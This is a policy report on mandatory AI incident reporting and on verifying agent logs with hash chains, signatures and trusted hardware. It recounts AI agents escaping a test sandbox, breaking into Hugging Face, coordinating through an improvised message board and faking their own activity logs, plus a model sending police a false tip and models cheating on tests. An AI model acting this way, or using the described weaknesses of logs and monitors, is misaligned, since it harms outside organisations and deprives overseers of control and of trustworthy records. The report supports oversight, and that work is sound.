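NHTSA says the reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. They are much less useful for comparing companies. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may learn of a crash almost immediately, while another may never hear about a similar crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the better-equipped manufacturer may therefore report more crashes. Companies also don't have to say how many cars they have or how far those cars have driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash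 rates. Similarly, an AI provider with thorough logs could look worse than a careless competitor because it records more incidents.

In 2026 commenters asked NHTSA for several additions to its reporting order, including near misses, mileage and independent verification of the reports. NHTSA rejected them all for now, mostly because they would add work or delay. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider some of these additions then.

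A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 showed how much the regulator depends on the company's honesty. A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The car's cameras and sensors had recorded the crash, but NHTSA's order required only a written report.

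The public sees less than the regulator does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that redacting the narrative can deprive safety researchers and the public of valuable information about how a crash happened.

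For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative. It released all 17 in 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. Tesla still withheld all three fields in its reports on two fatal crashes from October 2025. In both, a Tesla with driver assistance switched on had stopped in a live motorway lane, and another vehicle hit it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that the public reports do not explain why either car stopped.

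### The main design choices

The five systems differ most in who holds the data, how the authority gets it, and how tightly the rules define the format.

| System | Data | Timing and route | Who holds the data | Format | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch gambling vaults | Bets, games and bonuses | Recorded in near real time; regulator fetches | Each operator, in a separate database | Binding schemas | Each operator pays for its vault |
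| Consolidated Audit Trail | Every step of every order | Companies send by the next morning | A company that the exchanges own | Detailed fixed fields | $250 million a year by 2025 |
| DSA Transparency Database | Moderation decisions and reasons | Platforms send almost in real time | European Commission | Fixed fields, some free text | No total available |
| Chinese electric vehicles | Position, speed, battery, faults | Cars send every 30 seconds or faster, through carmakers | Carmakers and public platforms | National standard | No total available |
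| NHTSA's crash reports | Individual crashes | Companies send within five days or monthly | NHTSA | Form with a narrative | About $2.4 million a year in company staff time |

When the regulator fetches data from a vault, it can take only the records it needs and leave most of them with the company. But the company still controls the machine that holds the evidence. When companies send the data, the authority has its own copy, which the companies can't secretly change later, but the authority must pay to store that copy and protect it from attack. The American trading database has both problems, because an industry-owned company holds the central copy and brokers have fought for years over the cost.

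A precise format makes some errors much easier to find, though it doesn't guarantee accurate data. If a casino's records show a payout larger than the balance that follows it, a program can flag the mismatch. A program would need more than a platform's statement of reasons to tell whether the platform was right to call a video hate speech.

### Why conversations don't fit

The main difficulty with AI logs is their varied content rather than their volume. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and although its use has grown since, the American trading database already handles several hundred billion records a day. Those records are short and share the same few fields, whereas a prompt can be one word or a whole contract, and its meaning may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier.

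Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much of a certain painkiller is dangerous. One is a nurse checking a prescription, and the other has just written about wanting to die. A database that recorded only the time, the topic and the length of the answer would contain two almost identical rows. To tell the two cases apart, the authority would need the conversations or someone else's judgement about them.

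Sending the conversations would create a privacy problem that the trading database didn't have. The SEC could remove customers' names by telling brokers to leave certain fields empty. In a conversation, a name may appear mid-sentence, next to the person's illness, employer and street. Software can remove many such details, but it will miss some, and a person's story can identify them even without a name.

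The other option is for the provider to classify each conversation and send the authority only the label, which is roughly what platforms do under the DSA. The authority then sees only the provider's judgement. Two providers might define "self-harm" or "deception" differently, and a provider with a poor classifier would report fewer problems. The inconsistencies in the DSA database suggest that common categories would take years to settle, and platforms had the advantage of making moderation decisions long before they had to report them.

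The other feeds also serve fairly specific purposes. Dutch officials knew they needed to check bets and taxes, and Chinese officials knew that batteries could overheat. A general-purpose model may help with homework one minute and write software the next, so its regulator can't list in advance every field that might matter. Licensing also can't reach everyone, because people who run downloaded models on their own computers, like customers of an illegal casino, generate no records for the regulator.

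Agents' actions fit the pattern much better than conversations do. Each tool call in the lamp shop's log could be a row with fixed fields, and a regulator could check millions of such rows automatically if companies filled in the fields the same way. But a chatbot could encourage the second painkiller user to take an overdose without calling any tool, and a feed of tool calls would then miss it.

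## Which events should trigger a report?

When an authority has no continuous feed of logs, what it learns depends mostly on which events the law makes reportable. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but officials in California, where OpenAI is based, said their law did not require a report.

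### The Hugging Face breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any instruction to do so.

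Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions that took place within a few hours. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took these details from a technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI also disclosed there that the agents had entered other companies' systems.

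OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board, that 700 joined the attack, and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than what OpenAI knew and when.

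### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found it uncertain whether each was met. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion probably did not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. The event must also show a materially increased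 risk of a catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

The finding about faked logs came out more than two weeks after Snow spoke. It makes it much easier to argue that deception occurred, but does little to settle whether the risk of a catastrophe had increased. In September the agency still defended its position, telling Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

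A basic problem with the law is that a developer has to establish deception and increased risk before it knows whether it must report, and establishing either may take a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

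### Why OpenAI notified the EU

The most likely reason is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025. The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt, and the Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents.

The AI Act is less clear. Fischer and Presta note that the breach didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition. The Commission interprets the definition more broadly in its guidance, but that guidance isn't binding.

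It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the breach mainly on a research model it had never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases, so companies can't assume that internal models are exempt.

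Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models behind that breach as unreleased. If every agent had run on that model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that Article 55 did not apply. A developer that had not signed the code could also have argued that a breach without serious harm was not a serious incident.

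OpenAI has reported its other incidents unevenly. It filed an EU report after outside researchers discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki. But it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

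OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face breach, but the AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic, over agents that hacked outside organisations.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

The visa applications were among several uninstructed actions during testing that Anthropic disclosed in October. In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

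According to Hoefer, the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour limit like New York's would have brought the notice forward by only days. To shorten that earlier delay, a law would have to require developers to check their agents' logs within a set time, at least for tests in which agents can reach the internet.

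In other cases, the company already knew about the incident. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the government. A short reporting deadline would have helped if the breach had counted as a reportable event.

### Four possible triggers

A law could require a report after actual harm, after a risk of harm, after a listed behaviour such as unauthorised access, or once a count passes a set number.

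Actual harm is the easiest trigger to defend because it produces few reports and a company can usually tell whether someone has died or a power station has stopped working. But the public and the authorities would probably hear about such events anyway, so a law with a very high threshold adds little to what they know. It would have added nothing in the Hugging Face case, because the harm to the victim was real but far below the threshold in SB 53.

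A trigger based on risk could have applied earlier, while there was still time to prevent the breach. Its weakness is that the company that would have to report also makes the first estimate of the risk. OpenAI's staff looked at the activity on 27 June and decided to let the test continue, so they probably would not have told an authority that day that a serious breach was likely.

Companies need less judgement to decide whether to report an event if the law lists specific behaviours. If the law listed "an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system", OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as soon as it connected the breach to the test, without first deciding whether the agents had deceived anyone or whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

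The list's wording matters, however. Neither the visa applications nor the police tip clearly involved unauthorised access, because both were sent through public forms. The definition of a control incident in October's voluntary federal practices would fit these cases better, because it depends on whether an agent broke its operator's limits. Hoefer notes that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

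The federal definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. That makes sense for research, since a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its limits unprompted need different remedies. But if a law used this definition as a trigger for reporting, a company would again have to find the cause before it knew whether to report. A law could avoid this by requiring companies to report both kinds of event and explain the cause later.

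A list of triggering events can also be too broad. The lamp shop's delivery agent opened a customer database without permission, which is unauthorised access in the ordinary sense. If every such event had to be reported, a national authority would receive reports about thousands of small businesses. Limiting the duty to frontier developers, or to unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, would remove most of these reports.

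A volume threshold works well for some harms and badly for others. The 17,000 actions against Hugging Face would have exceeded almost any limit on unauthorised actions. They might not have reached a limit based on the number of people whose data was exposed, since it was unclear in July whether the agents had taken any customer data. A volume threshold could also miss a single action such as the police tip, even though a believable false tip could send officers to an innocent person's door.

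Counting events is more useful when each one looks minor. A recruitment system that wrongly rejects one applicant may not attract attention, but a thousand similar rejections could reveal discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for concentrating on one-off failures of a single agent. A law with a volume threshold would also need a rule for grouping events. Otherwise a company could treat the actions of 700 agents as 700 small incidents, each below the threshold.

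The table applies these triggers to the four events, using what was known at the time for the June alert. The volume threshold is an invented limit of 1,000 unauthorised actions.

| Trigger | Hugging Face breach | 27 June alert | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or major damage | No | No | No | No |
| Materially increased risk of catastrophe | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
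| Unauthorised access to another organisation's system | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| More than 1,000 unauthorised actions | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

The fourth trigger covers the most events, but it leaves the company to decide which actions are "significant". The third is narrower and much easier to apply. A law could use both, requiring a quick notice of access to outside systems and a slower report on other actions that broke the operator's limits.

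### Near misses and internal testing

The June alert is the best argument for reporting near misses. If a 72-hour rule had covered it, an authority would have heard about the agents' activity by 30 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. The authority might have asked why the test was still running, or warned other developers to look for similar behaviour.

It might also have done nothing, and OpenAI might never have sent the report. The federal practices define a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Staff who saw no need to stop the test could have concluded that the alert did not meet this definition. A clearer rule might require a report whenever an alert shows agents communicating in a way their operator did not set up, but few lawmakers would have thought to include that before June.

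*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, though it notes that no agreed definition of an AI incident existed in July 2025. A near miss can show which safeguard failed without anyone being hurt, and a collection of near misses can show which failures recur.

GovAI, a research organisation, made near misses the first of seven recommendations in September 2026. The brief, by Zaheed Kara, calls on policymakers to:

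1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source;
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which give companies that report some legal protection;
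7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these recommendations correspond to problems that occurred in July. Hugging Face could see thousands of hostile actions on its servers, but days passed before OpenAI linked them to its own test. Better tracing could have shortened that delay. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked within limits that OpenAI had negotiated. An independent investigation required by law would not have to be bound by such limits.

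The second recommendation matters because developers are usually the first to use their own most capable models. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers may also run these models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, especially when testing a model's limits. In the Hugging Face case, this combination of early use and fewer safeguards affected an outside company before the public could use the more powerful model.

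California's regular risk summaries already cover internal use, but a developer can report less by making fewer assessments. SB 53, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes. Arnold and Llerena warn in general terms about the incentive to assess less, and they recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments.

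They also think companies could be allowed to report many events periodically, in combined and anonymised form. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate response. For others, a company could send a simple notice while it dealt with the problem and a fuller account afterwards. This would make a duty to report near misses much less burdensome, but an alert like the one in June would be of little use in a summary that arrived in September.

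### Objections to a broad duty

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued for a narrower duty two months before the breach. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it accepts that governments need formal reports of some incidents. But it wants them to define those incidents precisely, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and to consult the companies that would have to report.

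The concern about vague definitions is justified. If a law required reports of "concerning behaviour", one developer might report every test in which a model cheated while another reported none. An authority comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the first developer's models were more dangerous. The dispute over whether the EU's definition covers the Hugging Face breach shows that even a long legal definition can leave companies unsure what they must report.

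The forum also warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones would be harder to find. Developers run huge numbers of tests, and models often try to cheat in them. METR, for example, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An authority would learn little from a report on every attempt, and it would receive far fewer reports if developers had to report only attempts that reached a system outside the test.

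The forum prefers that companies share information about near misses voluntarily. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and it says this has already led to concrete safety improvements. It fears that companies would share less with each other if they might then have to report the same information to the government. It also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, because companies that report early may get the cause wrong.

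The EU already uses a fairly simple solution to the deadline problem: a short first report, followed by a complete one. The preference for voluntary sharing is harder to assess. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures about the Hugging Face breach contained far more detail than the short statement SB 53 requires, and few laws would have made it admit outside investigators. But Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the takeover of the German wiki.

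Voluntary sharing can produce very good reports from a company that cooperates, but it can't ensure that an authority hears about an incident. OpenAI has said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing misbehaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

Companies also have reason to object because a candid report can help someone sue them. It may show what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew beforehand. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so their main protection is to write less down.

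OpenAI's experience in California will have made this fear more concrete. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's poor security practices. Whether or not the lawsuit relies on it, OpenAI had already disclosed that its staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. A lawyer at another developer might well advise against publishing such a detail.

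### Safe harbours

A safe harbour could reduce this fear by limiting the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends pilots, which seems sensible because a badly designed safe harbour could protect negligent developers.

Lawmakers would have to decide how much protection to give companies that report. The Commission's incident template offers very little, since it states only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger rule would prevent regulators and private claimants from using the report itself as evidence, but still let them obtain the underlying logs and question staff. A still stronger rule would cancel fines for the incident if the company reported it promptly. Complete immunity, however, could leave a victim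 such as Hugging Face unable to recover its losses.

Since the 1970s, American aviation has given pilots limited protection when they report their own mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the event was not an accident or a crime. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect with frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one had written a report.

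If a similar rule had covered the June alert, OpenAI could have reported it without giving claimants a document to use in court. The protection should not have extended to the decision to continue the test. Otherwise a developer could report a danger, continue anyway, and use the report to defend itself when someone was harmed. A company could also lose the protection if it failed to preserve its logs or filed a false or misleading report.

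In the United States, the scope of a safe harbour would depend on who created it. California could waive its own penalties under SB 53, but those are small compared with the cost of a major lawsuit, and the state can't stop federal agencies or other states from acting. The White House task force advised only federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report. Only Congress could create protection that applied in every state.

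A safe harbour also does nothing about incidents that a company fails to notice. Anthropic could not have reported the police tip in July because it did not find the tip until September.

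## How can an authority know the logs are complete and unaltered?

A company that reports an incident promptly may still hand over an unreliable log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), drawing on the METR and Redwood Research investigation, reports that agents in OpenAI's July test tried to edit or delete records of their own activity. A company may also want to alter a log before a regulator reads it.

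The authority has to check the logs' coverage, completeness and integrity. Coverage means that the logging software records the right kinds of event. If the lamp shop's log has no permission field, its coverage is poor even if all ten entries are present and untouched. Completeness means that no entry is missing, so removing entry 6 would make the log incomplete. Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, so changing "212 customer records" to "1" would break the log's integrity.

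Cryptography is very good at exposing changed entries and fairly good at exposing missing ones. It does almost nothing for coverage.

### A hash chain on three entries

A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives the same code.

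A hash chain uses each code to calculate the next, so every code depends on all the entries before it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use this formula:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

H is the hash function, c is the chain code, seq is the entry's sequence number, m is the hash of the entry itself, and ‖ means the items are joined end to end. The table applies the formula to entries 5 to 7 of the delivery agent's log. The codes are invented and four characters long, whereas a SHA-256 code normally has 64.

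| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry | Items joined and hashed | Chain code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Opens customer database | a3f0 | 7c1e (chain code of entry 4), 5, a3f0 | 91bd |
| 6 | Receives 212 customer records | 5e27 | 91bd, 6, 5e27 | d40c |
| 7 | Books 14 couriers | 08b9 | d40c, 7, 08b9 | 2f66 |

Suppose an employee later changes "212" to "1" in entry 6. The hash of the entry changes from 5e27 to c812, so its chain code changes from d40c to 6ab3. The content of entry 7 is unchanged, but its chain code depends on the one before it and becomes e15f. An authority that recalculates the chain will get e15f where the log has 2f66. If the log also stores the earlier codes, the authority will find the first mismatch at entry 6.

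If the employee deletes entry 6 instead, the numbering jumps from 5 to 7. The employee could renumber entry 7 as 6 to close the gap, but the calculation would then use 91bd and 6 instead of d40c and 7, and the final code would again be wrong.

A more careful employee would recalculate every code after the edit and replace the old ones, so the forged log would be consistent. As Duddu and colleagues point out, anyone can calculate a valid chain for a forged record, so the chain doesn't show who produced it. The employee could also delete everything after entry 4, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the authority needs a copy of 2f66 that the employee can't reach.

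### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature makes forgery harder. The logging software signs each chain code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. This prevents forgery by an employee who doesn't have the secret key, but not by a company that controls it or an agent that finds it in a settings file, as the delivery agent found its login. Brömme suggests keeping keys in protected hardware and separating the people who run the agents from those who manage the evidence.

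Sequence numbers also need an independent source, especially when many agents work at once. Brömme proposes passing every event through a separate gateway that numbers it and links it to the previous event.

The most useful protection is to regularly send the latest chain code to an outside party that records when it arrived. This could be a timestamping service or a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Brömme prefers a blockchain but accepts the alternatives, as long as they aren't controlled by the people and agents whose conduct is logged.

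A supervisory authority could hold the codes itself. A company that sent one SHA-256 code every minute would transmit about 46 kilobytes a day, and nobody could read a customer's name or a trade secret from them. The company would then be committed to one version of its log before anyone knew about an incident. This would technically be a continuous feed, but it would avoid most of the objections to sending the logs themselves.

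The interval between codes matters because an outside timestamp shows only that an entry existed by a certain time. If the lamp shop's provider sent a code every hour, it could rewrite the record of the 09:00:47 database search until ten o'clock. Brömme would send codes immediately for important events, such as human approvals and changes to an agent's permissions, and in batches for routine messages. The software can combine a batch into a single code using a Merkle tree, which lets an authority check one entry without seeing the others.

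An authority could also get false alarms. If a company exports its log with the dates in a different format, the hashes will no longer match, even though the meaning is the same. They will also stop matching if the company removes customers' names before handing over an extract. The rules would have to specify the log format, and the software would have to hash sensitive fields separately so that a company could remove them without breaking the chain.

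### An intact log can still be false

All these methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. If the delivery agent's software had recorded "receives 1 customer record" at 09:00:47, the chain would have preserved the false entry. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and record a harmless substitute. An event that the software never records gets no sequence number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering.

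Comparing the log with records kept by the customer database and the courier firm would expose some of these problems. Officials could also hold a test conversation with a system, without telling the provider, and then request the log. If the conversation is missing or the log leaves out much of what happened, they have good reason to doubt the provider's other logs.

### KNOX and trusted execution environments

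A company can also run the logging software where neither the agent nor the company itself can easily alter it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran and keep the data hidden from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A regulator can check that signature without trusting the company.

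Duddu and colleagues published KNOX in October 2026 as a design for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the AI Act requires EU member states to set up. It runs an AI agent inside protected Intel and NVIDIA chips, in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order. The resulting plan also sets out which operating-system functions the agent may use, which privacy laws apply, and when the agent must stop.
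2. The agent proposes a tool call.
3. A monitor compares the call with the plan and blocks it if it doesn't match. If the call would disclose personal data, another AI model judges whether the disclosure complies with the GDPR or with HIPAA, the American health privacy law.
4. KNOX adds the call, the checks and their results to a hash chain. At the end of the run, the processor signs the final code.

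KNOX would probably have blocked the delivery agent at entry 5, because opening the customer database would not have been in the plan. It might also have blocked some legitimate work, because the plan has to include the exact arguments of each call and the delivery agent gets the addresses only after reading the order list.

The regulator sees the planned and attempted tool calls, the monitor's decisions, and the processor's signature. It also sees a hash that confirms which model ran, but not the model's weights. The owner of the machine sees only encrypted memory. KNOX gives customers less privacy from the regulator, since a tool call's arguments may include a name or an address.

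Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 cases involving 40 simulated services, such as Gmail and Slack. The agents ran on three fairly small open models. KNOX blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it. The monitor alone missed some unauthorised operating-system calls made from inside a tool, but a second layer of controls stopped them.

The legal judgements were less reliable. With one of the three models, KNOX let through about 18% of the unlawful disclosures. It also blocked 4% to 10% of the lawful ones, depending on the model.

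In tests with all the checks switched on, KNOX added at most 0.42% to the running time. Signing a whole run took about four milliseconds, while the tasks took seconds or minutes. These figures exclude the overhead of using protected hardware, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The tools in the tests returned placeholder answers, so the results don't show how KNOX would perform with a frontier model doing real work across hundreds of chips.

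KNOX also assumes that nobody attacks the machine physically. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching devices to their memory. This limitation is serious for a regulator because the supervised company may own the machine and have long, unsupervised access to it. Attackers may also infer some secrets from the processor's timing.

Even an unbroken signature covers only what happened inside the protected environment. A developer could run well-behaved agents in KNOX and others on an ordinary server outside it. An authority would need another way to learn about that server, such as an inspection or a whistleblower.

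### What vendors can already produce

Most companies don't run their agents in anything like KNOX, but their suppliers already keep some useful records. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

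The table shows the methods that matter most for logs.

| Record | Availability | Main limit for an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text processed per request | All four vendors | Shows how much the model was used, not for what |
| Customer account behind a request | All four vendors | Identifies the account, which may run many agents |
| Region that handled a request | Most vendors | Doesn't prove which machine did the work |
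| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | The provider can check the signature, but an outsider can't |
| Model's written reasoning | Several vendors, sometimes only as a summary | May not match how the model reached its answer |
| Hardware proof of which model ran | Two to three years away | Vendors have the hardware but don't offer the proof with their main model services |
| Certificate for each output | Five to ten years away | Exists only in research |
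| Zero-knowledge proof | Five to ten years away | Far too slow for large models |
| Energy used per request | Speculative | No vendor offers it |

A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or the user's input. This would be ideal when a regulator doesn't trust a developer and the developer doesn't want to share its model. But producing such a proof for a frontier model takes orders of magnitude more computation than is commercially viable.

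Usage counts may be more useful for now. Providers return them to the customer with each answer and use them for billing. An authority could detect a session deleted from a provider's log by comparing the log with the customer's copy of the counts. This wouldn't work for agents that a developer uses internally, since no customer has a second copy.

The existing records are also short-lived. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. An authority that first hears of an incident four months later may find no logs left to verify.

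"In production" is also a fairly weak standard, because it means only that a vendor sells the technology, not that the record would be reliable if the vendor were dishonest. Ansari found 13 of the 20 methods adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs the models itself. A commercial developer has fewer resources than a state, but it also controls the systems that write most of these records.

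### The logging standards

Coverage depends on deciding which events belong in a log, and the EU is leaving much of that decision to technical standards. The first standard written for the AI Act came out in July 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) shows that it covers quality management. The two logging standards that Smith described, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still drafts in June.

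VDE, a German technology association, summarised an earlier draft of the international standard in *EU AI Act* (2025). The draft requires logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. When an error occurs, the log should show what failed, how serious the error was, whether the system tried again, and whether it alerted anyone. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, although an annex offers a sample. Two recruitment companies could therefore follow the standard and still produce logs that the same program can't read. The Dutch gambling regulator avoided this problem with binding schemas.

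On security, VDE's summary mentions backups and control over who can read, write or delete logs. It doesn't mention hash chains or outside timestamps.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ties logging more closely to the AI Act. It has separate sections on events that may reveal a hazard, a substantial modification of the system, or a problem after sale. It also requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. This should help with cases like the delivery agent, where nobody may think to log permissions until an agent exceeds them.

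Consultation on the European draft opened on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That would give providers of recruitment systems about six months before their logging duties begin. Publication could come sooner under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC would then have to leave consultation comments for the next version.

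A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. If the final standard includes few requirements for protecting logs from the provider that keeps them, an authority will find it harder to insist on more.

### Tracing an action to an agent and a cause

Even a complete and unaltered log of the July attack would be confusing if it attributed everything to one shared login. Brömme therefore recommends tying each event to the verified identity of an agent, person or system before hashing it. KNOX also records how a planning model divides a task among several agents and what each agent is allowed to do, so an extra or missing agent changes the signed record.

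This kind of tracing works best inside one company. A cloud vendor can trace requests to a customer account, but hundreds of agents may share that account. A target such as Hugging Face could tell which agent was responsible only if the agent carried an identifier like those Chan and colleagues propose.

Investigators also need to know why the agent acted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the answer depends largely on what each investigator can access. In their invented example, a financial advice firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be corrupted training data, a corrupted document in the firm's database, hidden instructions in something the assistant read, a model update, or a weak permission check.

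The model's provider can examine the weights and training data, and it traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has only the prompts, documents, logs and tool calls. It can show that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the permission checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion.

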